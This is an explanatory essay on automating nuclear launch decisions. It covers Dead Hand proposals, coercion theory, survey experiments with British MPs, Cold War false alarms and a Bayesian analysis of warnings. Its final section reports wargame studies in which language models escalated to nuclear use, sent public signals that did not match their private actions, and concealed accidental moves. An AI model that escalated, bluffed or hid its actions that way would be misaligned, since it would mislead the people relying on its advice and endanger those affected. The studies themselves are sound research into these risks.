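Five years later they gave more detail in War on the Rocks' *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*. A new president would work through attack scenarios with advisers in peacetime and choose a response to each. In manual mode the system would only remind the president of the choice that best fitted the attack under way. In automatic mode it would authorise that response itself. The president would switch to automatic during a crisis and tell the adversary so. To prevent errors, several algorithms of different design would have to agree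 at each step, and a human would step in if they did not.

The manual mode has considerable merit. Presidents do not take part in the regular nuclear exercises, so they would face a real attack without practice. Thinking about the options beforehand seems better than first hearing them by telephone with seven minutes left. Nearly all the criticism concerns the automatic mode.

Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, summed up the original proposal as giving AI control over the launch button. In War on the Rocks' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, Depp and Scharre share Agahi's doubt about how well software understands the context that helps people recognise a false alarm. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, an earlier version of their paper, quote Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, who see many uses for AI in deterrence but want accountable people to make every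 decision to use a nuclear weapon.

Despite its name, the proposal also differs from Perimeter in what would trigger it. Perimeter waits for nuclear explosions, while the American version would respond to "inbound weapons". It would therefore launch on warning without a president's decision, giving up the check that makes the Soviet design tolerable, which is waiting for explosions. Requiring several algorithms to agree would partly replace that check. If three programs each wrongly reported an attack once in a thousand cases, and their errors were independent, all three would be wrong together once in a billion cases. But programs that use the same satellite can all produce the same error if its data is misleading. If the programs disagree, the system has to find a human, with perhaps six minutes left.

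Faster computers also do little against stealthy weapons, because they can't respond to a cruise missile that no sensor has detected. AI might pick a faint signal out of the noise, but a system tuned to respond to faint signals will raise more false alarms, and with the system connected to the weapons, a false alarm could trigger a launch.

The article also hardly discusses submarines, which already let the United States ride out a first strike without truck-mounted missiles. Lowther and McGiffin could fairly answer that a six-minute attack on Washington might prevent anyone from sending the submarines an order. But the United States could address this by making sure that someone who can give the order survives, or by delegating authority to commanders, as it once did, without building a machine that fires before anything has exploded.

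### Threats that would be suicidal to carry out

Suppose one nuclear-armed state threatens to strike another if it crosses a certain line. If the other state has submarines that would survive the strike, carrying out the threat would lead to the attacker's own destruction, so the adversary may well not believe it. The threat is hardest to believe when it is meant to protect an ally. Charles de Gaulle, the French president, asked whether the United States would really trade New York for Paris.

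The economist Thomas Schelling answered that a state can threaten to run a risk even where it could not credibly threaten a deliberate act. Schwartz and Horowitz retell his example of two climbers roped together. Neither will believe a threat to jump, but one can step closer to the edge, where he might slip, and the other may then give in. In the related game of chicken, two drivers head toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws his steering wheel out of the window wins, as long as the other driver can still steer.

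Leaders can limit their own ability to back down in several ways, such as putting missiles on high alert, delegating authority to officers or making public promises, but a person must still choose to fire. Automating the launch would remove that choice, and a computer has no fear of dying. Schwartz and Horowitz quote the political scientist Dan Reiter, who calls such automation perhaps "the most extreme form of tying hands".

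Such a threat can work even if it is very unlikely to be carried out. In an invented example, a challenger gains 10 by crossing the line and loses 1,000 if the defender strikes. If the chance of a strike is *p*, his expected gain from crossing is 10 − 1,000*p*, which is zero when *p* is 1%. A challenger who puts the chance at 0.2%, because he thinks the defender's leaders are sane, expects to gain 8, so he crosses. If an automatic system raises the chance to 3%, he expects to lose 20 and does not cross.

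The threshold rises with the potential gain. For a gain of 100, the chance of a strike would have to exceed 10%, so a machine that deters a small grab might not deter a large one.

The machine's owner also risks an accidental launch. If that risk is 0.1% a year, the chance of at least one accidental launch over 30 years is 1 − 0.999³⁰, or about 3%. If the owner also loses 1,000 when the victim retaliates, the expected loss over the period is about 30. If the owner loses 10 each time somebody crosses the line, the machine would have to prevent three crossings in 30 years to break even, without counting deaths in other countries. Nobody knows the true accident rate, and no state could learn it by testing.

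The risk of an accidental launch also deters less than it might seem to, because a system that could launch by accident at any time threatens even a challenger that shows restraint. The challenger has a reason to show restraint only if aggression makes a strike more likely, or if backing down gets the system switched off.

That last possibility explains why both the 1985 Soviet scheme and the American proposal would turn on the automatic mode only in a crisis. At the same rate of 0.1% a year, one month of operation carries a risk of less than 0.01%. But the rate is unlikely to stay the same in a crisis, when forces move about, exercises look like preparations for an attack and attackers probe computer networks. The machine would be on when its sensors had the most activity to misread.

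Automated retaliation is harder to demonstrate than throwing a steering wheel out of a car window, because an adversary cannot see whether a program is running or whether a leader has kept a secret override. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a state could stage a test, announce the system publicly or tell its adversaries in private. They think even a doubtful claim could work. If there is a 5% chance that the system is real and certain to fire, the challenger faces a risk well above the 1% threshold. But if the leader has kept an override, retaliation still depends on a suicidal choice that nobody expects him to make.

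### What British MPs and the public did with an automated threat

No state has ever tried to coerce another with an automated launch system that it said was running, so Schwartz and Horowitz ran survey experiments instead of studying historical cases. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia is still under Putin and has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

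One version of the scenario left the final decision to Putin. In the other, he announced that AI would launch automatically if Russian early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. All respondents read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order, and those given the second version also read that the automatic system was on. Respondents then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, and said whether they would support crossing it.

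The first survey covered 800 members of the British public in September 2023. The second, with about 1,060 people in February 2024, was a harder test because it dropped a sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The third went to 117 members of Parliament in October 2024. Because that sample was small, every MP read both versions in random order.

| Effect of automating the threat | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
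|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that Russia strikes if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (39.1% against 38.5%) |
| Support for crossing the line | Lower | No significant difference | About 9 points lower |
| Estimated chance of an accidental strike | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

In the first survey, 20% of those who read about the automated threat strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9% of those who read about Putin deciding. Even so, between 42% and 47% supported crossing it. Automation did not make people significantly more afraid of Russia in general or more supportive of military spending. Schwartz and Horowitz had expected both effects to be among automation's drawbacks for the aggressor.

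The results for MPs are the hardest to explain. MPs were less willing to defy the machine than to defy Putin, but they did not think the machine was more likely to fire. According to the theory, people back down because they believe the threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when the opponent was a computer that nobody could bargain with, or may have thought that voters would forgive a retreat from something so unprecedented. They tested neither explanation in the survey. The difference could also be partly due to chance, since a p-value of about 0.02 is moderate evidence in a survey of 117 people with three outcomes.

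Schwartz and Horowitz had first shown respondents a vaguer warning, in which Putin told NATO to keep out but did not mention nuclear weapons. After that warning, MPs put the chance of nuclear use at 34.3%. An explicit nuclear threat raised their estimate by about four percentage points, and automating the threat added almost nothing more. So an aggressor seems to gain more credibility with British politicians by making a nuclear threat explicit than by automating it.

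The design probably overstates the effect of automation, because respondents knew the system was on. A real government would have to guess, and might suspect a bluff. Most MPs would also have no part in the decision, and answering a questionnaire is very different from making it in the Cabinet Office with Russian tanks in Tallinn. The study is decent evidence that an automated threat can frighten people into caution, but it cannot show how much a prime minister would concede.

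### Defence and coercion

Perimeter was defensive, since it would act only after a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, warn that a state could use the same technology to protect a conquest. The state would seize a neighbour's territory, connect its own missiles to a computer and dare the neighbour's allies to intervene.

The incentive to automate is stronger here than in defence. Most governments already believe that a nuclear-armed state would retaliate if its capital were destroyed, so automation makes that threat more credible only where an attack could kill the leaders or cut their communications with the nuclear forces. Almost nobody believes that a state would accept its own destruction over part of Estonia, so automation could make that threat much more credible. A country with few weapons and an exposed leadership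 might want automation so that it could still retaliate after such an attack. Russia, or another country with a large, secure arsenal, would gain more from using it to back threats over territory.

The trigger would also be much easier to set off by accident. In the survey scenario, the computer responds to missile launches and strike aircraft, which are common near any war, so a training flight or a stray missile from a different battle could set it off. Perimeter, by contrast, requires a nuclear explosion. A state that used automation for conquest would therefore expose itself and everyone within range to a far higher risk of accident than a state that used it as a last resort.

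Russian politicians already use Dead Hand's name as a threat. In August 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, deputy head of Russia's Security Council, reminded President Trump on Telegram how dangerous the "legendary" Dead Hand could be. Trump responded by sending two nuclear submarines to what he called appropriate areas, il Giornale reports. The threat did not make Washington more cautious, but it was a weak test of deterrence because Medvedev had set no red line and did not say that the system was switched on.

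According to a Royal Australian Air Force summary, the 2026 article proposes deterrence, safeguards and bans on nuclear automation as remedies. Schwartz and Horowitz had earlier suggested that threatened governments declare in advance that they will not give in to nuclear threats. That could make an automated threat seem less worthwhile, but it would also limit the declaring government's options. If the other side really had automated its launch system, neither side could then back down.

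## What do past false alarms show about letting machines judge an attack?

A system that launches on warning has to tell a real attack from a false alarm. No country has faced a nuclear missile attack, so most of the evidence on how well people and machines do this comes from false alarms. Enough records and testimony survive to reconstruct four of them, from 1979, 1980, 1983 and 1995. The popular account of each is more dramatic than the evidence supports.

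### The simulated attack of 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD's command post inside Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, showed a mass Soviet missile attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter in a memo that a test scenario had entered the live warning display, and that the computers had automatically passed the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. The memo is attached to *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), a note by Odom, a White House military aide.

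Officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon also received data directly from some of the satellites and radars, which were working normally and showed no missiles. The officers noticed the mismatch within a minute, and a conference of senior commanders concluded in under six minutes that there was no attack. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, but the president was not aboard.

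Kimball (2019) writes in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe* that American bombers and missiles went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had raised their alert level. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake, an account that the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls a distortion. Software testing the computers with a simulated attack somehow reached the live display, and NORAD could never reproduce the exact fault. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer but had not received the money for it.

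The best-known story comes from the memoir of Robert Gates, a later CIA director. William Odom wakes Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then 2,200. He withdraws the warning a minute before Brzezinski would have phoned Carter. Gates heard this from Brzezinski, and it fits poorly with Brown's account of officers who saw the anomalies almost at once. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) describes a different call five weeks earlier. At 4 a.m. on 3 October, the Pentagon told Odom that one missile had been launched off Oregon, but the object was an old rocket body falling out of orbit. Gates's story may combine the two alarms.

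That autumn Odom opposed the new option to launch under attack. In a memo that the National Security Archive later published, he called the warning systems "just not good enough" to show that American silos were under attack.

### The faulty chip of 1980

Seven months later, another false alarm came from NORAD's outgoing messages. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), reconstructed the episode. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a filler message to show that the lines worked. The message had the format of a real attack report, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. On 3 June 1980, a faulty chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos.

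At 2:26 a.m. the display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed more. Officers phoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, but they still ordered bomber crews to start their engines. The missiles vanished from the display, and then land-based missiles appeared. After that, submarine-launched missiles appeared on the Pentagon's screens.

The officers decided within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and command posts were seeing different attacks. NORAD could not see what it was sending out. The Pacific Command's airborne headquarters took off even after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat.

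The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that the error returned on 6 June, while NORAD was trying to reproduce it, and that some bomber crews started their engines again. Yet Brown told Carter in July that the suspected 46-cent chip had not failed again in tests. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the country had come nowhere near launching a nuclear war. According to the National Security Archive, however, Brown privately told Carter that he considered the situation "very serious".

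Officers could dismiss both American alarms because a second path from the sensors contradicted the display. A simple program could have made the same comparison. After June 1980, Strategic Air Command told its duty officer to compare the two sources, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers. In *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), GAO, Congress's audit office, praised the repairs but warned that no system could cover every exception. In 1985 GAO found that false events had not stopped.

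### Petrov and the Soviet satellites

People who want humans to control nuclear weapons often cite the Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov correctly judged the alarm to be false, but he probably did not prevent a war, although Arab News credits him with preventing a mistaken nuclear strike in a 2026 article on AI in war.

Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the centre that ran the Soviet early-warning satellites. A computer reported one missile launch from the United States, then four more, and changed its message from "launch" to "missile strike". Petrov recalled in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) that the computer gave the warning the highest reliability rating. His crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault.

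However, the operators who watched the satellite pictures saw no missiles. Petrov also thought a surprise attack was unlikely and that the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He knew the satellites were new and gave false alarms. The high reliability rating made him suspicious, because the signal had to pass 28 or 29 checks and he doubted it could have passed them all. He reported a false alarm, though he later put the odds of a real attack at 50-50. An investigation found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting. According to Chatham House, a British research institute, sunlight had reflected onto the infrared sensors.

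Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, corrects much of the Petrov legend. The BBC says Petrov decided not to report the alarm, but he reported it as false, and the computer had probably already sent the warning to the General Staff. Two other command centres were between his post and the General Staff, and Podvig thinks one of the three centres would have recognised the error. Even if all three had believed the warning, the most drastic step available to them was the preliminary command, and Soviet leaders would still have waited for nuclear explosions before launching.

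Petrov's accounts also vary. PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), a hostile Russian article, notes that he said in some interviews that he was forbidden to use the visual operators' reports and in others that he relied on them. It also quotes a retired general who said the satellites were still on trial and had no role yet in launch decisions, but Podvig dates their formal acceptance to December 1982.

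Petrov's judgement is still impressive. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022) points out that the satellites' designers were especially proud that computers made the assessment. Petrov contradicted the computer without knowing what his superiors would do.

### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

On 25 January 1995, the Russian radar at Olenegorsk, near the Norwegian border, made no technical error when it detected a large rocket launched from Norway. The rocket was a Black Brant XII, a research rocket carrying instruments to study the northern lights. Its altitude and range resembled those of the Trident II, an American submarine missile, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022).

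Norway had announced the launch in advance. Podvig thinks the notice probably never reached the radar operators. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2005) suggests that officials may instead have received the notice but overlooked the size of the rocket. Norway had launched more than 600 rockets from the same site, all of them smaller.

The alarm reached at least one command centre in Moscow. Officials there quickly recognised the mistake, though it is unclear how they dismissed the alarm, according to Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020). The article also quotes a former CIA official who called the incident the most dangerous moment of the missile age.

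This reputation rests largely on President Boris Yeltsin's claim the day after the alert that he had used his nuclear briefcase. EUCOM, the American military command for Europe, repeats the story that aides brought him the briefcase during the alert. Podvig reports that no disinterested source with knowledge of the events has confirmed that story, and some evidence suggests that aides showed Yeltsin how the device worked the following day. Nobody has claimed that he issued even the preliminary command.

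The operators needed to know about a letter announcing the launch, and they could have learned of it from an ordinary database of such announcements. A more accurate radar would not have prevented this alarm.

### How much an alarm proves

The same arithmetic applies to all four cases. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, and a warning system detects 99% of attacks but raises a false alarm on 0.1% of days without an attack. These figures are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones.

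In ten million days there would be 100 attacks, and the system would detect 99 of them. It would also raise about 10,000 false alarms. Only 99 of its roughly 10,100 alarms, or about 1%, would be genuine, because peaceful days are so much more common than attacks.

The same result follows from Bayes' rule, which shows how far evidence should change a belief. The odds of an attack after an alarm equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the ratio of the detection rate to the false-alarm rate, which here is 0.99/0.001, or 990. An alarm is therefore strong evidence of an attack, but the odds beforehand are very low.

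| Illustrative case | Chance of attack before the alarm | Chance that the alarm is genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Peacetime, one sensor | 1 in 100,000 | 1% |
| Crisis, one sensor | 1 in 100 | 91% |
| Crisis, one sensor with ten times as many false alarms | 1 in 100 | 50% |
| Peacetime, two independent sensors agree | 1 in 100,000 | 91% |
| Peacetime, second sensor repeats a tenth of the first one's false alarms | 1 in 100,000 | 9% |
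| Peacetime, second sensor repeats all of the first one's errors | 1 in 100,000 | 1% |

The same signal from the same sensor means something very different in a crisis than in calm times, because the risk of war varies so much. In a study of how likely nuclear deterrence is to fail, Hellman estimates that the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis probably accounted for more than 10% of all the risk in 66 years. That would make it at least 75 times as dangerous as an average month.

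Sensors can't measure how likely an attack was before the alarm, so someone has to estimate that from the political situation. Petrov assumed it was unlikely. His leaders might not have agreed, since they feared an American first strike and had ordered intelligence officers to look for signs of one. Chatham House says the resulting reports were often inflated. An AI system that used those reports might well have rated the alarm as more credible than Petrov did. Even a 91% probability that an attack is real is a poor basis for a launch, because a leader who fired on every such alarm would start a nuclear war by mistake about one time in eleven.

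The real false-alarm rate has sometimes been higher than the illustrative one. In the eighteen months to June 1980, American officers held 147 conferences to evaluate possible threats to North America, about one every four days. Hart and Goldwater list four alarms that escalated to a conference of senior commanders. They were the simulated attack, the faulty chip, the falling rocket body, and a Soviet training launch in which one missile seemed to be heading for the United States. Those four alone amount to a false alarm on about 0.7% of days. At that rate, the peacetime figure would fall from 1% to little more than 0.1%.

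A second sensor is a strong check only if its errors are almost entirely independent of the first one's. If the second sensor repeats just one in ten of the first one's false alarms, the chance that an attack reported by both is real falls from 91% to 9%. Chatham House reports that Petrov checked the computer readings from other satellites, which matched the warning. Those readings were weak confirmation because the satellites belonged to the same system. The visual operators were a better check because they looked at the pictures and did not rely on the algorithm's output.

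### No real attacks to learn from

Machine learning depends on examples, and there are no real nuclear attacks to provide them. Engineers have recordings of missile tests, space launches and false alarms, but these show only what a non-attack looks like, or how a few missiles behave on a planned route, so nobody can measure the 99% detection rate used in the calculation. The false-alarm rate can be measured, but an operator would need about 3,000 days, or eight years, without a false alarm to be 95% confident that it is below 0.1% a day, and the equipment and the missiles would change in that time.

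Engineers can substitute simulations for real attacks, generating millions of examples with different missiles, routes and weather. This works well for teaching software the physics of a missile's flight, which engineers understand well. It is much less useful for unexpected events, because a simulation contains only what its designers thought of. Scouras, writing on how to assess the risk of nuclear war, describes many past close calls as unanticipated and idiosyncratic. Few designers would have included a faulty chip that put twos in the count of incoming missiles, or a research rocket whose launch notice failed to reach radar operators.

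Training a model on simulated attacks also creates a problem, because the model will classify a good simulation as an attack, and simulations have entered live warning systems more than once. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Soviet Far East demonstrated his equipment to a visiting party official by running the combat computer in training mode, without telling his superiors. The General Staff received a warning of a Chinese missile attack, and according to Podvig, the early-warning army cancelled it about seven minutes before the supposed impact. If software had judged that attack, or NORAD's in 1979, from the same data that appeared on the screens, the data might have matched its training almost perfectly. The software would have needed a separate connection to the sensors to reject the attack.

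An enemy would also try to deceive the system. In 1980, American satellites compared the heat of each launch with records of earlier Soviet missiles, so a missile with an unfamiliar signature could have been hard to identify. An attacker might learn which features the software relies on and disguise them, or fake an attack to provoke a response. Independent sensors protect less well against deception than against random faults, because an attacker can target them at the same time, while random faults rarely coincide.

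After the chip failure, Hart and Goldwater asked whether the crews, who had handled the false data well, would have recognised a real attack that came just after it. An enemy could create that situation on purpose by causing several false alarms first. Petrov's reasoning has the same weakness. A rule that five missiles cannot be a real attack would have been right in 1983, but an enemy who knew the rule could send five missiles to destroy the command centres before the main attack.

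### The case for better software

People who favour AI in early warning can accept all of this and still argue that the old systems were bad and better software would raise fewer false alarms. Software like the signal-checking tools that Agahi describes might have caught the lighting error of 1983. In the peacetime example, cutting false alarms to a tenth would raise the share of alarms that are genuine from 1% to 9%, and cutting them to a hundredth would raise it to about 50%.

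The larger benefit would be fewer alarms. At the illustrative rate, officers face a false alarm about once every three years. A hundredfold improvement would reduce that to once in almost three centuries. This would remove most chances for a fatal mistake, provided that officers still questioned the rare remaining alarm.

People also make serious mistakes. On 1 September 1983, less than four weeks before Petrov's alarm, Soviet controllers mistook a Korean airliner for an American reconnaissance plane. The fighter pilot following it reported flashing lights but still received the order to fire, and all 269 people on board died. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analysed more than 60,000 judgements by about 2,000 national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident and especially prone to false positives, the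 error that matters most in early warning. Two minutes of training significantly improved their performance. Their judgements were not about live missile warnings, but they give little reason to think a random officer would do as well as Petrov.

The historical cases are also a biased sample. If someone had believed a false alarm and started a nuclear war, there might be no historians left to record it. Four safe outcomes are also too few to show that the risk was low. If each alarm had carried a 10% chance of a launch, all four would still have ended safely about two times in three. The record also leaves out machine successes, because nobody writes about the false signals that software discards, so the famous cases are mostly ones in which a machine failed and a person noticed.

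These objections weaken the claim that human intuition saved the world. They are much weaker against the case for independent evidence and time to check, which helped in all three Cold War alarms. They also don't show that automatic launch would be safer. Even with a hundredfold improvement, half of all peacetime alarms would be false. If the optimists are right about the software, governments should use it to filter signals and test sensors, because refusing would mean accepting avoidable false alarms. If the sceptics are right, software that does well in trials could still fail when conditions differ from those trials, so officers would need sensor data that the software has not processed, and leaders would need forces that can wait.

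The choice of filter also depends on the consequences of missing an attack. A filter strict enough to remove nearly all false alarms will probably reject some real attacks too. A country with submarines at sea could still retaliate after such an error, so it can use a strict filter. A country that depends on vulnerable land-based missiles has more reason to choose a loose one and accept the false alarms.

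In 1983, the Soviet Union planned to absorb an attack before retaliating, which gave it a large margin for error. Russia's margin may be smaller today. Its 2020 nuclear doctrine allows nuclear use after "reliable data" on a ballistic missile launch against Russia or its allies, and the 2024 version extends this to a massive launch of aircraft and other air and space weapons. Podvig suspects that the actual procedures have changed little and that the wording is partly meant to leave potential attackers uncertain. If he is wrong, a false alarm like Petrov's would be much more dangerous now than in 1983.

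## How do AI models behave in simulated nuclear crises?

A large language model would more likely help compare possible responses to a nuclear attack and recommend one than judge whether the attack is real. Researchers have tested this use by putting language models into wargames, which are structured simulations of a conflict, and recording their choices. The same models use nuclear weapons almost every time in some games and almost never in others, and much of the difference seems to come from how the researchers set up the game.

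### The experiments of 2024

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In each simulation, one model played eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. Each country could choose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike. The simulations started with an invasion, a cyberattack or no conflict. Most of the models escalated even without an initial conflict. The countries they played tended to build up arms against each other, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Rivera and colleagues found no reliable way to predict when a model would escalate.

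*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared AI models with human experts in a simulated crisis between American and Chinese ships near Taiwan. The game had 21 possible actions, none of them nuclear. In the study, 214 national security experts played in 48 teams, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then simulated teams playing the same game. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o.

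This study's results were mixed, although later papers often cite it as evidence that models are more aggressive than people. All three models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but the two newer models were also more willing than the experts to let an AI weapon pick targets. Oddly, GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often when the briefing included the president's priorities, one of which was to avoid escalation. The models were also poor at imitating people. Describing the players as pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to the models' choices.

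### Payne's tournament

The best-known experiment came two years later. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn the models chose from a list of 30 actions, which Payne adapted from the "escalation ladder" of the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn. Eight were concessions, up to complete surrender. One returned all forces to their pre-crisis positions. Eleven were diplomatic, economic or conventional military moves, and ten were nuclear. Payne scored each action, from −95 for surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but the models saw only the descriptions.

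In each turn, the model first assessed the situation, its opponent and its own judgement, then predicted the opponent's next move, and finally chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time, and each learned only afterwards what the other had signalled and done.

Payne measured bluffing by recording the models' signals and actions separately. GPT-5.2's actions roughly matched its signals 75% of the time, Claude's 72% and Gemini's 50%. Claude's signals were reliable when little was at stake, but when it took stronger action, including nuclear moves, it usually went further than it had signaled.

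No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing. The mildest action models took was returning to the starting positions, which they chose about 7% of the time. Nuclear threats seldom made the other side back down. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of all nuclear moves, including signals, and after only 14% or 18% of the most serious ones (the paper gives both figures).

### What the 95% counts

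Most reports on the study quote a figure of 95%, which the paper uses for two different things. One is the share of games in which both sides made at least a nuclear signal, and the mildest signal was an announcement that nuclear weapons were "under consideration". The other is the share that reached "tactical nuclear use", meaning that at least one side took an action numbered 450 or higher. Both work out at 20 of the 21 games. King's College London's own press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), uses the figure for signalling in its headline, threatened strikes in its first sentence and tactical use in a quotation from Payne.

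| Level reached | Games, at least one side | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signal or more (125+) | 100% (both sides in 95%) | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| "Tactical use" or more (450+) | 95% | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of a strategic strike or more (850+) | 76% | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war (1,000) | 3 occurrences | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The last three columns give the share of each model's 14 appearances, counting a game against itself as two.

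The second 95% may also include games without a nuclear explosion. The actions numbered 450 and above include three kinds of limited strike and two threats to destroy cities (850 and 950). Payne mentions three occasions when a side made such a threat and nobody had yet used a weapon. If those were three separate games with no later strike, only 17 games, or 81%, would have had an explosion. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* reports a detonation in 20 of the 21 matches, which the published figures don't establish.

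Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* reports tactical use in about 75% of games. That figure is probably the average across the three models, which reached 450 in 32 of their 42 appearances. It is compatible with the 95% figure, which counts a game if either side reaches 450.

All-out war was much rarer. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and the other two cases came from a rule that simulated accidents. Whenever a model took a nuclear action, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the program would replace that action with one up to three steps higher on the ladder. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one game and a set of tactical strikes in the other, and the rule turned both into all-out war. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, questions how Payne designed and interpreted this rule.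 The rule is severe near the top of the ladder, because any accident after a final warning means all-out war.

Under the rules, only the affected model learned that its move had been accidental, and Payne's instructions prompted it to consider telling its opponent. No model did so in the 46 turns with accidents, and the opponents treated the moves as deliberate.

### What deadlines changed

Nine of the games had no deadline, only a 40-turn limit. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, but half ended well before the deadline because one side had won. Against the other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. It reached 450 in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one. Excluding the game it played against itself, chance alone would produce a difference this large less than 2% of the time. Claude and Gemini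 escalated about as far on average with a deadline as without one, so the finding applies mainly to GPT-5.2.

The games with and without a deadline also had different stories. Those without one were about alliances and rising powers, while the others included a plot to overthrow the government and an imminent nuclear attack. One of the prompts contains the words "success requires decisive nuclear action". Payne acknowledges that this design can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. The best evidence for a real deadline effect comes from a race for mineral deposits, in which nobody's survival was at stake but whoever held more territory on turn 15 took everything. GPT-5.2 played this game twice, and both times it reached at least 450 and won.

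A game's deadline also lets a player strike on the last turn without facing retaliation, whereas real leaders would have to live with the consequences. Two of Payne's games ended with such a strike.

The scoring also gave models that played to win good reason to escalate. The side that took the stronger action usually gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Threats to destroy cities counted fully only after one side had used a nuclear weapon. Nuclear combat wore down both sides' forces, but the score did not include civilian deaths. Human players might have escalated under these rules too.

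### The same model in other games

A small test in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) suggests that models' goals affect whether they escalate. The two analysts, from the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, set up a border dispute between two nuclear powers and let the models choose their own goals and describe their moves in their own words. The crisis ended without war, and did so again when the analysts gave one side extra tactical nuclear weapons. The models used nuclear weapons only after the analysts told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

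They ran each version only a few times, and their set-up differed from Payne's in at least two ways, so they don't claim to know which change mattered. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that language models simply tend to choose nuclear weapons.

Two larger studies from August 2026 treated the model as an adviser. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), nine models advised a nuclear-armed country on the last move of a game against one without nuclear weapons. The models were told that the leadership expected to win and that a launch would bring instant victory with no retaliation. Even when their side was about to win anyway, GPT-5.2 and three other models recommended a launch in all 30 English runs. Claude Opus 4.6 never did, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did in 40% of runs.

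Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, got nearly the opposite result. Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios. About half were military crises, and the rest concerned arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the country and the wording and asked each version five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the military crises, each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, but threatening to use them in 8% to 22%.

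The three of these studies that published model names all tested GPT-5.2. It almost never recommended nuclear use in Jensen and colleagues' study and almost always did in Touchent's, while in Payne's its choices varied with the type of game. A claim about how readily GPT-5.2 chooses nuclear use therefore means little unless it describes the situation.

Part of the gap arises because Jensen's team counted single answers, while Payne counted whole two-player games, which lasted about 16 turns. If each player had an independent 2% chance of using a nuclear weapon on every turn, 47% of such games would include nuclear use (1 − 0.98³¹). A model that looks restrained in a single answer could be dangerous if people consulted it throughout a long crisis.

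### Unstable advice

In Jensen's study, recommendations also changed when nothing important about the crisis had. All five answers to the same question agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something non-nuclear in others. Two officers who asked the same question could therefore get conflicting advice on whether to threaten or use nuclear weapons.

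Consistent advice could still be unsafe. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers of the eight models but also recommended nuclear use most often, at 1.9%.

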